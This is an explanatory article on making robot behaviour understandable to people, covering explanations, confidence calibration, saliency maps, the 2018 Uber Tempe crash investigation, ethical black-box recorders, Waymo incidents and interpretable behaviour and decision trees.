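# Human-understandable robot behaviour and robot-to-robot communication

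## What makes a robot understandable, and to whom

Research on understandable robots is about how people can tell what a robot is doing, why, and what it will do next. Most of this work belongs to human-robot interaction, a field that draws on robotics, psychology and design. The work has become harder as engineers replace hand-written control programs with networks trained on data. Robots also exchange information with each other, often in forms that no person can read. In both cases, people risk losing oversight, which is the ability to know what a robot is doing, foresee what it will do, intervene in time and establish afterwards what happened.

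For example, two robots are searching a damaged building for survivors. Robot A has camera images showing that rubble blocks a corridor halfway along. Robot B will enter the same corridor from the other end in about twenty seconds. An operator, a person who directs or supervises one or more robots while they work, is watching both from a vehicle outside and has to decide whether to stop B. Stopping B needlessly would delay the search, but wrongly letting it continue could get it stuck or bring down more of the ceiling.

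Her screen shows robot B heading for a blocked corridor, which could have several explanations. A's software may have classified a hanging plastic sheet as rubble. B may have received A's warning and be correctly heading for a storeroom short of the blockage. The warning may never have arrived, or it may have arrived without changing B's route.

These possibilities sit at different points in a sequence: perception, decision, action and message. In perception, a robot turns sensor readings into an internal picture of its surroundings, and the operator can ask what A's camera picked up and how certain the classification is. In decision, the robot selects a goal or a route, and she can ask why B is heading for this corridor when others are open. Action is the movement itself, and she can ask what the motors will do in the next few seconds and whether B can still stop. A message carries information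 from one robot to another, or to a person, and she needs to know what A sent, whether B received it and whether it changed anything. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* describes robots that already cooperate in this way, a humanoid and a two-armed robot from different manufacturers that communicate to hand tasks over to each other.

### Written rules and learned policies

The rule or trained network that turns a robot's observations into actions is its policy. A programmer can write one out: if the map marks a corridor as blocked, drop it from the route. Hand-written control can be just as plain at the level of single motors. *End-to-End Language-Action Model for Humanoid Whole Body Control* (2026) uses a humanoid, the Unitree G1, in which one formula sets the torque τ at each joint:

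τ = Kp (q_target − q) − Kd q̇

Here q is the measured joint angle, q̇ is how fast it changes, and Kp and Kd are numbers that engineers choose. The first term pulls the joint towards its target like a spring, and the second resists fast movement like a damper. Anyone with the log can check by hand why a motor pushed as hard as it did. But the formula, which runs 200 times a second, takes its targets from a policy that runs 50 times a second. If that policy is a trained network, the formula explains how the arm reached an angle but not why that angle was the target.

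Robots learn tasks from examples. A roboticist in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* explains that somebody steers the robot through a task by remote control hundreds of times, and engineers train a model on the recordings so that the robot can do the task. The trained model is a very large set of numbers, and an engineer cannot point to one of them as the rule for what to do when a corridor is blocked.

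A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a trained network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. *Gemini Robotics* (2025), Google DeepMind's technical report on an early VLA, presents it as a single generalist model that controls robots directly. Given B's camera images and the instruction "search the east wing", a VLA can produce motor commands without producing a route or a sentence that the operator could check. Some systems add a second model for planning. UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots* describes the newest Gemini system as using one model to analyse instructions and video and make a plan, and another to generate the movement commands. People can then look at the plan, but the step from plan to movement still happens inside a network.

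Engineers give up rules that people can read mostly because those rules don't work well enough outside the situations their programmers had in mind. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) used a two-armed robot to compare a conventional control program with GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose language model that chose movements from camera images. On the harder of two object-selection tests, the program succeeded 30% of the time and the model 90%. This was one small test on one robot, but it illustrates why engineers are tempted to give up readable code.

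By late 2026, learned policies were doing narrow jobs on production lines. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced Google DeepMind's most capable vision-language-action (VLA) model on 10 November. A humanoid running the model moved metal brackets from bins to trays at Mercedes-Benz plants in Hungary and Germany, and succeeded in 96% of attempts, according to *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (Infobae, 2026).

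General language models are further behind, and their performance varies widely by task. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested nine of them on controlling a simulated G1 in ten household and industrial tasks. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. Every model walked the robot to its goal without disturbing a package in every episode, yet all nine together got only five dishes into a dishwasher rack in 90 episodes, and no laundry ended up in the washing machine. The models do even worse on long jobs. Báo Mới's *AI vẫn bất lực khi điều khiển robot* (2026) reports on another simulated test, Robots' Last Exam, where none of nine models completed any of 16 full workflows with a robot body, although the leading model completed 46 of 80 tasks when the testers set the steps separately.

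The models in the Artificial Analysis test steer by writing code, which a person can at least read. The code doesn't show why the model produced it rather than some other code, because that was determined inside the network.

### Understanding as a fit between two pictures

In *Understandable Robots*, Hellström and Bensch (2021) define one agent's understanding of another as how much it knows about the other's "state of mind", with successful interaction as the purpose. The phrase covers perceptions, knowledge, intentions, capabilities and limitations, and does not imply that robots have experiences. The operator's understanding of Robot B therefore depends on knowing things such as the contents of its map, its current destination and the height of rubble its wheels can climb.

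A person's mental model of a robot is a picture of the robot's knowledge, goals and abilities, which the person uses to predict its behaviour. Hellström and Bensch write M_R for the robot's actual state and m_R for the person's model of it, and express the person's understanding as the mismatch |M_R − m_R|. A smaller mismatch means better understanding. The expression can't be calculated literally, since there is no unit for the distance between a belief and a route plan. Hellström and Bensch leave how to estimate the mismatch, among other questions, to the designer of each application.

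A robot can act to reduce the gap between what a person expects it to do and what it plans to do. For example, suppose an autonomous car is not going to brake for a pedestrian who has started to cross. The car's software infers from the pedestrian's step into the road that the pedestrian expects the car to slow down. Because that expectation conflicts with its plan, the car honks and flashes its headlights, and the pedestrian revises the expectation. The inference could be wrong, since the software has no access to the pedestrian's mental model and has to guess it from one step. The pedestrian may not have noticed the car. Honking suits both cases, but a subtler signal might not.

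Suppose the operator in the damaged-building example thinks B has not been warned about the rubble, when B has received A's warning and its route ends at the storeroom. Her picture of B is wrong in only this one respect, so one line on her screen ("destination: storeroom, 6 m before blockage") would correct it. A live feed of B's motor torques would give her far more information but would not correct the error. Even an accurate mental model does not stay accurate. Bensch describes understandability as continuous adaptation, because robots' capabilities and people's insight into them both keep changing. After a software update, B may treat warnings differently, and the mental model the operator built up over months would then mislead her.

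### Readable mechanisms and explanations after the fact

Designers can improve the fit in two ways. In *Re-Framing Transparency, Interpretability, and Explainability for Multi-Agent Systems*, Woodgate, Collins and colleagues call a system intrinsically interpretable if its designers constrained it so that people can follow how it works, and a method post hoc if it extracts some insight from a finished, otherwise opaque system. The written rule about blocked corridors is intrinsically interpretable. If B instead runs on a VLA, and a separate program composes a line for the operator such as "Stopped: corridor blocked", the explanation is post hoc.

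When a robot's mechanism is readable, people can see what caused its action, but only for the parts of the decision that the mechanism covers. Suppose B follows the written rule, but a neural network decides which corridors count as blocked. Although the rule correctly explains B's detour, the operator can't learn from it why the network classified a plastic sheet as rubble.

Post hoc explanations carry a different risk because they can be plausible without being faithful. An explanation is plausible if it sounds right to the person who receives it, and faithful to the degree that it reflects the process that produced the action. Suppose B stops at a corridor and its screen reads "Stopped: corridor blocked". The corridor is blocked, so the operator believes the explanation. But most of the blocked corridors in B's training data were dark, and its policy learned to stop in the dark, so the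 screen gives the wrong reason for the stop. The next day B drives into a blocked corridor that is lit, and the operator does not intervene because they have come to rely on the explanations. Engineers could have discovered that B was responding to darkness by clearing the rubble, leaving the lights off and checking whether B still stopped.

*IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021), a paper on a draft standard for the transparency of autonomous systems, builds this concern into its definition of transparency. Transparent information must be honest, relevant to the causes of the action, and in a form that is meaningful to the person receiving it. The last condition matters because faithfulness alone is easy to achieve. A printout of every number inside B's network would be perfectly faithful, but no operator could use it.

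### Who needs to know what, and how fast

What counts as meaningful depends on who is asking. Winfield and colleagues distinguish users, bystanders and the wider public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses, who rely largely on information the other groups have. In *Making Robot Behaviors Automatically Transparent*, Walker (2025) expects people's roles to vary around any flexible robot, so a firefighter who supervises robot B in the morning may be a bystander in its path by noon.

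The operator has twenty seconds, and her questions are about this corridor and this robot. More information can hurt her. Walker considers it a hazard when a robot overwhelms people with status reports or distracts them with badly timed alerts, and thinks poor transparency can be worse than none. The operator has to learn much of what she needs to understand before the mission, when she has hours. Winfield and colleagues suggest that users of a care robot might ask it hypothetical questions, such as what it would do if they fell, to learn how it would behave in situations that haven't come up. In training, the operator could ask B what it does when a warning conflicts with its own map.

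A bystander is a person near a robot who does not control it but may be affected by it, such as a survivor in the hallway with a second or two to react, no screen and no training. That person needs to know which way B is going and whether its sensors have detected anyone there. Hellström and Bensch discuss a robotic forklift that projects light onto the floor. A simple version shows its planned path all the time, while a more elaborate one predicts where a nearby person is walking and marks the spot where the two would collide. The draft standard starts with a more basic aim, that people should be unlikely to mistake the machine for anything but an autonomous system, and then adds warnings and information about the data the machine records.

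Safety certifiers work before deployment and can take weeks or months. They want to know how the policy behaves across all the buildings it may enter, rather than in one corridor. Winfield and colleagues propose that certifiers see, at a minimum, documents on how the manufacturer checked the system, and at more demanding levels the source code, the test materials and the origin of the training data. The origin of the training data is especially important for a learned policy, because the code for running a network reveals little about what the network has learned.

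An accident investigator may also have months, but can only use what somebody arranged to record. The investigator needs the events leading up to the accident and, ideally, the robot's internal decision process before it. Winfield and colleagues take the aircraft flight recorder as their model. Recordings from many sensors soon become too long for anyone to watch, so Walker developed methods that condense them into summaries, which helped people locate and diagnose failures in user studies. Summaries are poor records, however, because whoever writes one has to guess in advance what will matter, so B should record far more than it displays.

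### Four requirements, and actions that nobody can undo

Oversight requires four things, and a robot can meet some of these requirements but not others. The operator has to *know* what B is doing now. She also has to *foresee* what it will do, and a screen can show B's position and map perfectly without showing whether it will turn off at the storeroom. She has to be able to *intervene* in time to make a difference. Finally, someone has to be able to *reconstruct* the events later.

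Whether an operator can intervene in time depends partly on the sum of several delays. Suppose she needs six seconds to notice and read a warning and eight to decide, the radio link takes one, and B needs two to halt. That uses seventeen of the twenty seconds available. If A's report reaches her screen four seconds late, B enters the corridor before it stops. An explanation that takes four seconds longer to read has the same effect, however faithful it is. Existing robot systems already have delays of this sort. Gemini Robotics 2.5 runs on cloud servers, which adds latency to its commands. Understanding Robots' *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* reports that GPT-6 Astra pauses for seconds at a time before its next movement.

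Which requirement comes first depends on the consequences of an error. Ward's *Interpretability requirements* contrasts projects that must be able to explain an accident afterwards, for legal reasons, with projects where no accident is acceptable and people therefore need to predict the system's behaviour. Robot projects tend towards the second kind because robots can do physical damage that can't be undone, whereas a person can correct a chatbot's wrong answer before anyone acts on it. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* reports an experiment, run alongside the humanoid benchmark, in which Artificial Analysis told the models that a dish was fragile and seven of the nine broke it at least once. Somebody can reset a simulated scene, but if B dislodges rubble and closes a survivor's only way out, people could use a complete log to explain how it happened and the exit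 would still be closed.

Stopping the robot is not a safe default either. A halted robot can block a doorway, and a survivor in the storeroom may run out of time while the operator waits for better information. The operator needs to predict the effects of her command as well as what B would do without it.

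## Showing and recording what a robot perceives

Robot A's warning about rubble depends on several processing steps, and a mistake in any of them could make the robot report a plastic sheet as a blockage. Engineers can show the result of each step to the operator, save it for an investigator, or do both. Displaying and recording serve different purposes, because a recording can explain an accident in detail even if nothing on a screen at the time would have prevented it.

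### From sensor readings to a prediction

One example is the software that was driving a self-driving test car when the car killed a pedestrian in 2018. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted the car, a Volvo, with radars, cameras and a lidar, a sensor that measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. The *Vehicle Automation Report* by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates transport accidents, describes how the software used the sensors' readings to predict where other road users would go.

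A robot's raw sensor readings are images, radar echoes and laser point clouds. An operator can understand a camera image directly, though live feeds from every sensor would be too much for her to follow. Saved readings take up more space than anything else in a log, but engineers can later run them through corrected software to test the correction.

Detection software marks part of the scene as an object and gives it a class. Uber's software had classes for vehicles, pedestrians and bicyclists, plus "other" for anything it couldn't identify. A screen can show a detection as a box on the camera image, labelled with the class. A log should record the box, the class, the time and the sensor that supplied the data.

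Tracking links detections of the same object over time, so the software can calculate its heading and speed. On a screen, a track can appear as a trail behind the object's box. The trail would help distinguish the plastic sheet from rubble, since only the sheet sways in a draught. In a log, each object needs an identity number so that an investigator can find when the software lost an object and began tracking it again as a new one.

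A map records the things that don't move. Uber's engineers drove each route beforehand to record its kerbs, lane markings and buildings, and the car worked out its position by matching its sensor readings to that map. Robot B has to build its map as it moves. The operator can view the map as a floor plan with the blocked areas shaded, but an investigator needs dated copies, because B may have corrected the map after choosing its route.

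The last step is predicting where each object will go. Uber's software gave most objects a goal based on their class (a vehicle in a lane would normally continue along it) and combined that goal with the object's track to generate possible paths. It gave "other" objects no goal and treated them as stationary. A screen can show the predicted path as a line ahead of the object's box, and a log can also store the other possible paths.

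A wrong class at the detection stage therefore produces a wrong goal and a wrong path, which is a good reason to save the output of every stage. A VLA may produce none of these intermediate results. Its engineers can still save the images and the movements, but they need probes to find out what the network represented in between. Probes are simple models that test whether a fact can be read from the network's internal numbers.

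### Confidence scores

Detection software usually attaches a score to each detection, such as "rubble, 90%". The scores are calibrated if they match how often the software is right, so about 90 of every 100 detections scored at 90% should be correct. Suppose engineers check 100 of robot A's 90% detections and find that 70 are correct. A calibrated detector would occasionally get 87 or 93 by chance, but 70 is far outside that range. These scores are 20 percentage points too high, so an operator who expects one in ten warnings to be false will find that three in ten are.

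Engineers often summarise the problem as the expected calibration error. They sort N detections into bins by score and calculate

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where n_b is the number of detections in bin b, and the other two terms are the share that were right and the average score. If A also made 100 detections marked 60% certain and 60 were right, the error over all 200 would be ½ × 0.20 + ½ × 0, or 0.10.

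*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) found that modern image classifiers tend to be overconfident, and that a simple repair often works well. The repair divides the network's raw outputs by a single number, the temperature, before converting them to probabilities. Engineers choose the temperature using labelled examples kept out of training. A temperature above 1 lowers the top probability without changing which class comes first, so the network makes the same mistakes, but its probabilities better match how often it is right.

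Calibration is an average over many detections, so a calibrated score can still be wrong in particular conditions. If A's 70 correct detections were 48 out of 50 in clear air and 22 out of 50 in dust, a corrected score of 70% would be too low in clear air and too high in dust. A calibrated detector can also be useless. If half of all corridors are blocked, a program that reports "blocked, 50%" for every corridor is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish blocked corridors from open ones. And objects that the software misses get no score, so a display of well-calibrated detections can still omit a survivor.

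### Heat maps

A heat map colours the parts of an image that most influenced a network's output. The simplest kind calculates how much a slight change to each pixel would change the score for "rubble". If the map for A's warning highlighted a dark doorway instead of the sheet, engineers would have reason to suspect that the network was responding to darkness.

Some heat maps barely depend on the network they are supposed to explain. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested this by replacing the learned numbers in trained image classifiers with random ones, layer by layer, starting from the output end. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that reflects the learning should change a great deal. Maps from plain gradients (the pixel-by-pixel calculation above) and Grad-CAM did change, but randomising the layers nearer the output hardly changed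 maps from Guided Backpropagation. A second test used networks trained on shuffled labels, which they could only memorise. Some methods still gave maps much like those from properly trained networks.

The methods that failed behave rather like edge detectors. They trace the outlines of whatever is in the picture, and people find these outlines convincing. An operator could conclude from a crisp outline of the hanging sheet that A had examined it closely, even though a network with random weights would have produced nearly the same outline.

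A heat map can pass these tests and still mislead. Even a good one shows which part of the image mattered but not why, since the same patch would light up whether the network had picked up folds of plastic or broken concrete. In a laboratory, engineers can cover the patch and check whether the score drops, but the operator has only twenty seconds, which is too short for this, so heat maps seem better suited to engineers than to her.

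### Do people benefit from seeing a robot's perceptions?

Colley, Eder and colleagues (2021) tested a perception display in *Effects of Semantic Segmentation Visualization on Trust, Situation Awareness, and Cognitive Load in Highly Automated Vehicles*. Semantic segmentation assigns a class to every pixel, and the display used augmented reality to overlay the classes on the road scene as colours. In two online studies, 32 participants saw a simulated drive and 41 saw a recorded real drive processed by real segmentation software. The display improved participants' awareness of the situation, and their mental effort stayed low.

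This is encouraging for passengers, but the participants took part online and had no real car to stop. Better awareness helps an operator only if she is looking, the display shows the relevant fact, and she has enough time to act on it, and none of these conditions was met in Tempe.

### The Tempe crash

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, Uber's test car struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The software was driving, and a safety driver sat alone at the wheel to supervise it. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the approach from the car's data:

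| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and next lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
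| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plan to steer around |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Emergency; braking suppressed for 1 second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Alert sounds; plan to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | | | Safety driver takes the wheel at 39 mph |

Radar detected the woman in plenty of time. But whenever the software reclassified her, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. It therefore treated someone walking steadily across the road as a series of new objects, each with no history of movement. The software never classified her as a pedestrian, and even if it had, it would not have assigned her the goal of crossing the road, because she was not at a crosswalk.

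The one-second delay at 1.2 seconds was deliberate, because Uber worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The software waited while it checked the hazard and gave the safety driver a chance to take over, but it did not alert her. By the end of the delay, braking within Uber's limit of 7 m/s² could no longer prevent a collision. In that case, the software was designed to alert the driver and slow the car gradually rather than brake hard to reduce the impact.

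The safety driver had a clear line of sight and street lighting. A tablet on the dashboard showed the car's progress along its route. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the woman and start to respond. But the safety driver was streaming a video on her phone. She looked down about 6 seconds before impact and looked up with about 1 second left. The agency named her distraction as the probable cause, with Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its drivers among the contributing factors.

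From the log, investigators could learn why a car that had detected someone 5.6 seconds away did not brake for her, which no witness could have told them. The safety driver told investigators that she had been using the tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's data showed no interaction for the previous 19 minutes. Uber gave investigators a playback of the sensor data, and they could compare the car's speed and movement with separate recordings by Volvo's control modules, which covered 8 to 15 seconds. Because of a slight communication delay, the data don't establish whether the car had begun its gradual slowdown before the safety driver took the wheel.

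The video had to be interpreted with more caution. The woman appears on the forward camera recordings only about 2 seconds before impact, which makes the crash look almost unavoidable for a human driver. Investigators who visited the road at the same time of night could see much further than the video showed.

Showing boxes and predicted paths on the tablet would probably not have saved the woman, even with a safety driver watching it. For most of the approach, the display would have shown an object standing still or moving along the next lane, both of which look harmless. The software did not place her even partly in the car's lane until 1.5 seconds before impact, so an alarm tied to its predictions would have come too late to prevent the crash, although it might have led to a slower impact.

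An alarm tied to the software's confusion could have sounded earlier. The software kept changing its classification of the woman between 3.8 and 2.7 seconds before impact, when a driver could still have stopped. Such an alarm might also go off for bushes and parked cars, and if it did so often, drivers would learn to ignore it. The car already had simpler safeguards in Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking. According to Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, the warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, and the braking would have avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and cut the impact speed below 10 mph in the other three. Uber had switched both systems off whenever its own software was driving, partly because its radars and Volvo's could interfere with each other.

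Uber also ran the saved sensor data through a later version of its software, which kept an object's history when its class changed and allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere. According to the NTSB, Uber reported that this version classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and would have started braking more than 4 seconds before it.

### The ethical black box

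Uber kept detailed data because it was still developing the car. A finished robot in a home or a warehouse may keep far less. Winfield and Jirotka (2017) proposed in *The case for an ethical black box* that all robots carry the equivalent of an aircraft flight recorder, which would continuously record sensor data and the robot's internal status.

*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) turned the idea into a draft standard for robots that interact with people. Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder can't affect the robot's behaviour. Each record carries a date and time and can include motor commands and actual positions, touch and distance sensor readings, battery level, sound, camera frames, a person's commands and the robot's replies. One field holds the robot's decision, such as "turn left", with an optional reason, such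 as "obstacle detected". When the memory is full, new records overwrite the oldest.

The draft suggests recording motors and short-range sensors every 2 seconds and a camera frame every 10 seconds, or less often if the robot moves slowly. Commands are logged whenever they occur. These rates may suit a slow household robot. At Tempe, recording every 2 seconds would have captured the software's classification of the woman only two or three times in 5.6 seconds and missed most of the changes of class. The draft also has no dedicated field for detected objects or their tracks, though manufacturers can add fields. Logging every change of class as an event, as the draft already does for commands, would add little to the log and would have preserved the crucial part of the Tempe sequence.

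To find out what investigators can do with such a recorder, researchers have staged accidents with volunteers. RoboTIPS, the research project behind the draft standard, reported that in a 2022 trial with a Pepper humanoid, two investigators correctly worked out the robot's part in the accident from the scene, the witnesses and the logs. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes a later trial that exposed more of the difficulties, using a powered suit that helps a warehouse worker lift boxes. The suit's recorder saved 12 values a second, six for muscle sensors and the resulting decisions, and six for the position, torque and temperature of the elbows.

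In the story that the volunteers acted out, a co-worker fell during a scuffle with the man wearing the suit, and later a box fell on the wearer's face. The investigators were confident that the suit had lost power when the box fell, because all the values had dropped to zero at that moment. The organisers had indeed disconnected it. The investigators were much less sure whether the wearer had pushed his colleague. The log contained no arm movement, which suggested that he had not, but a real fault that day had kept the muscle-sensor data out of the recorder.

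Even the zeros were ambiguous, because a broken recorder could also produce them. The investigators' debriefing led to a recommendation for a regular "heartbeat" entry to confirm that the robot is on and working. The investigators also found the muscle-sensor and control data hard to read and asked for software to plot or replay them. They wished they had studied the log before the interviews so they could have asked better questions, but warned that a log can be persuasive and misleading because it records only part of what happened.

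A record of what a robot perceives also omits whatever the robot fails to perceive. *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) describes a fictional case in which a care robot fails to raise the alarm after an elderly woman falls. The log has no entry for the fall because the robot never detected it. The log does contain faulty sensor data and lost connections to the home's network, but investigators learn the likely cause of the faulty data only from an interview, which reveals that a cleaner had been wiping the robot with disinfectant.

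The draft transparency standard by Winfield and colleagues ranks robots by what they offer investigators. At level 1, a device records the situation around the robot. Level 2 adds time-stamped sensor inputs, commands and motor outputs, and level 3 adds high-level decisions in a standard format. Level 4 adds the reasons for those decisions, though a logged reason can be plausible without reflecting how the robot actually made the decision. Level 5 adds tools for visualising the log, which the exoskeleton investigators lacked.

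### What displays and recordings cost

Storage and bandwidth depend mainly on the cameras. The draft black-box standard gives an example frame of 307,200 bytes. Recording one frame every 10 seconds would take about 2.7 gigabytes a day, or roughly double that in the text encoding the draft prescribes. At 30 frames a second, the same camera would fill about 800 gigabytes a day, and sending its images to an operator would take about 74 megabits a second. Video compression would greatly reduce these figures, but a robot with several cameras and a weak radio link in a damaged building would still have to choose what to send. It could transmit labelled boxes and keep the images on board.

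Overwriting old data saves space, but it is hard to guess how long to keep it. As Winfield and colleagues note, a flight recorder typically holds 17 to 25 hours of data and a car's recorder as little as 30 seconds. Thirty seconds would have covered the approach in Tempe, but the investigators in the fictional care-robot case needed a day of records to find that the network connection had been failing on and off.

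Longer recordings are also a greater threat to privacy. A care robot's recorder may hold pictures and speech from someone's bedroom, and bystanders may not know that the robot is recording them. The draft transparency standard acknowledges that transparency can conflict with privacy and security. In its example, a hospital cleaning robot logs high-level decisions but no personal data. This is a sensible compromise for a machine with few behaviours, but if the robot collided with a patient, investigators might need the pictures it didn't record.

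Displays take up the operator's attention. Uber originally had two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to make notes about the system. About five months before the crash, it removed the second person and introduced a tablet that made note-taking easier. The NTSB concluded that this increased the demands on the remaining driver, who now had to look away from the road to use the tablet. Recordings also need someone's attention, and Uber's supervisors rarely reviewed the video from its driver-facing cameras. After the crash, Uber went back to two people and installed a camera system that alerts a driver who looks away for several seconds.

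### Recording practice in 2026

Recent investigations of Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, show how much a fleet operator can now record. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports the NTSB's preliminary findings on an incident in Austin, Texas, on 12 January. A Waymo car stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights and extended stop arms. Its software then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "Is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus, but nobody was hurt.

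In this case the system told a human assistant in plain words, before the car moved off, that it was uncertain, and the assistant answered wrongly. Because a record of the exchange survives, investigators can trace the error to the assistant. A log of the car's movements alone would have suggested that the car had failed to detect the bus. To explain the wrong answer, investigators would also need the images on the assistant's screen and the length of time the assistant had to look at them.

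The same preliminary findings cover a Waymo car that hit a child in Santa Monica, California, in January. She had crossed quickly between queued vehicles, and she reported minor injuries. Investigators had video from the car and from a school surveillance camera, so they did not have to rely on the company's sensors alone.

A company with detailed records of individual incidents may still be unable to fix their cause. Waymo finished installing a software update for its school-bus problem across its fleet in November 2025. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, has opened an inquiry into whether the update worked, because most of the incidents happened after it.

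People outside these investigations have much less information. A journalist writing *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* for Understanding AI studied 78 serious crashes that Waymo reported to the regulator between August 2025 and March 2026. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo car from behind. The reports were detailed enough to reconstruct one case in which a car sat in a freeway lane for 2 minutes and 18 seconds before two other vehicles collided while passing it. But Waymo wrote the reports, and a reader can't replay the sensor data behind them as the NTSB's investigators did for Tempe.

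## Plans and control rules that people can read and question

Investigators could explain the Tempe car's response because engineers had written the rules that turned its predictions into steering and braking. When a trained network chooses how to steer and brake, there is no written rule to look up. Some controllers make choices in a form people can read, and people can question a few of them about the alternatives they rejected.

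### A behaviour tree for the search robot

A behaviour tree is a branching set of conditions and actions that a robot's software runs through from the top, many times a second. A small one for robot B might read:

- Use the first branch that applies:
  - Wait: if a person is within 2 metres, stop.
  - Detour: if B's map shows a blockage on its route, plan a new route.
  - Drive: move along the route.

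Suppose nobody is near B, and B has just added the rubble to its map after a warning from A. The wait branch doesn't apply but the detour branch does, so B plans a new route. On the next pass the route is clear and B drives on. The order of the branches matters as much as their wording. If an engineer moved the drive branch to the top, B would never stop for anyone, because that branch always applies.

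The operator sees B heading for the corridor with the rubble. If her screen highlights the drive branch, B's map shows no blockage on B's route. Either A's warning never reached the map, or the route ends at the storeroom, short of the rubble. The same branch is active in both cases, so she also needs to see B's map and destination.

In *Designing and implementing transparency for real time inspection of autonomous robots*, Theodorou, Wortham and Bryson (2017) describe an editor that draws a robot's plan as a graph whose elements blink when the software calls them. The software can make thousands of calls a minute, so they recommend letting people choose how much detail to see. A developer could trace a single action back to the sensor reading that triggered it, while an operator might see only the main branches.

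People may also want to know why a robot did not do something. *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (2025) adds a model of cause and effect to the tree, so software can work out what would have changed the decision. For B, the explanation might be "did not stop because nobody was within 2 metres". In simulations, the method produced correct explanations in real time.

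### Extracting a decision tree from a network

Engineers usually write behaviour trees by hand, so these trees can fail in situations that nobody had in mind. Another approach is to train a network and then copy its behaviour into a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no comparisons ("is the obstacle less than 0.8 m away?") that ends in an action. VIPER, a method that Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) introduced in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, does this in four steps:

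1. Let the network control the robot, and record each situation with the action the network chose.
2. Fit a decision tree to these records.
3. Let the tree control the robot, and record what the network would have done in each situation the tree gets into.
4. Add the new records to the old ones, fit another tree, repeat many times and keep the best tree.

Without the third step, the tree would have no examples of how to recover when its mistakes lead it into situations that the network would have avoided.

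VIPER also favours the situations where a mistake would be expensive. It samples each situation s in proportion to

w(s) = V(s) − min_a Q(s, a)

where V(s) is the total future reward if the network stays in control, and Q(s, a) is the total if the robot takes action a first and the network then takes over. The difference is the cost of the worst possible action. In a wide, empty corridor almost any steering will do, so w is small. Next to an open lift shaft it is large, and the tree uses more of its comparisons there.

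The weighting makes the trees much smaller. In the video game Pong, VIPER's tree matched the network's perfect score with 769 nodes (comparisons plus end points), while a tree built without the weighting needed 7,967. Both trees used a few numbers, such as the ball's position and speed, rather than the screen image. For the half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, VIPER's tree scored 4,014, or 96% of the network's 4,189, but it had 9,757 nodes.

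Bastani and colleagues used trees mainly because software can prove things about them. They extracted a 31-node tree for a simplified Pong, and a checking program found that the paddle could oscillate and miss the ball if the ball started near the edge of the screen. They added one rule at the top of the tree, ran the check again and proved that the corrected tree never loses. Each check took about five seconds. The proof relied on exact equations of the game's behaviour, which engineers rarely have for a building full of rubble.

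The original network did not have this flaw. An extracted tree is a different policy from the network, even if their scores are close, so it faithfully explains the robot's actions only if the robot runs the tree. If the network stays in control, the tree is a post hoc explanation that may be wrong where the two differ.

Large trees are also hard for people to use. The half-cheetah tree has 4,879 end points. To explain one action, an investigator can follow a single path, which would take about 13 comparisons if the tree is well balanced. Predicting the robot's behaviour in general requires understanding the whole tree. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes this objection to VIPER, whose deep trees people can trace but cannot work through themselves.

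Smaller trees tend to lose more performance on hard tasks. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) limited their trees to 1,024 end points. On a simple balancing task, the tree scored 488 against the network's 500. On the half-cheetah, it scored 56% as much as the network (5,023 against 8,898), and on a simulated walker, 46%. The half-cheetah result isn't directly comparable with VIPER's, because VIPER's tree was nearly five times as large and copied a much weaker network.

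Pruning can sometimes make a tree much smaller with little loss in performance. On a simulated lunar landing, Ringer and Tokic cut a tree from 1,024 end points to 32, and its average score fell from 237 to 206, although the scores varied widely between landings. They did not test whether people understood the smaller tree better.

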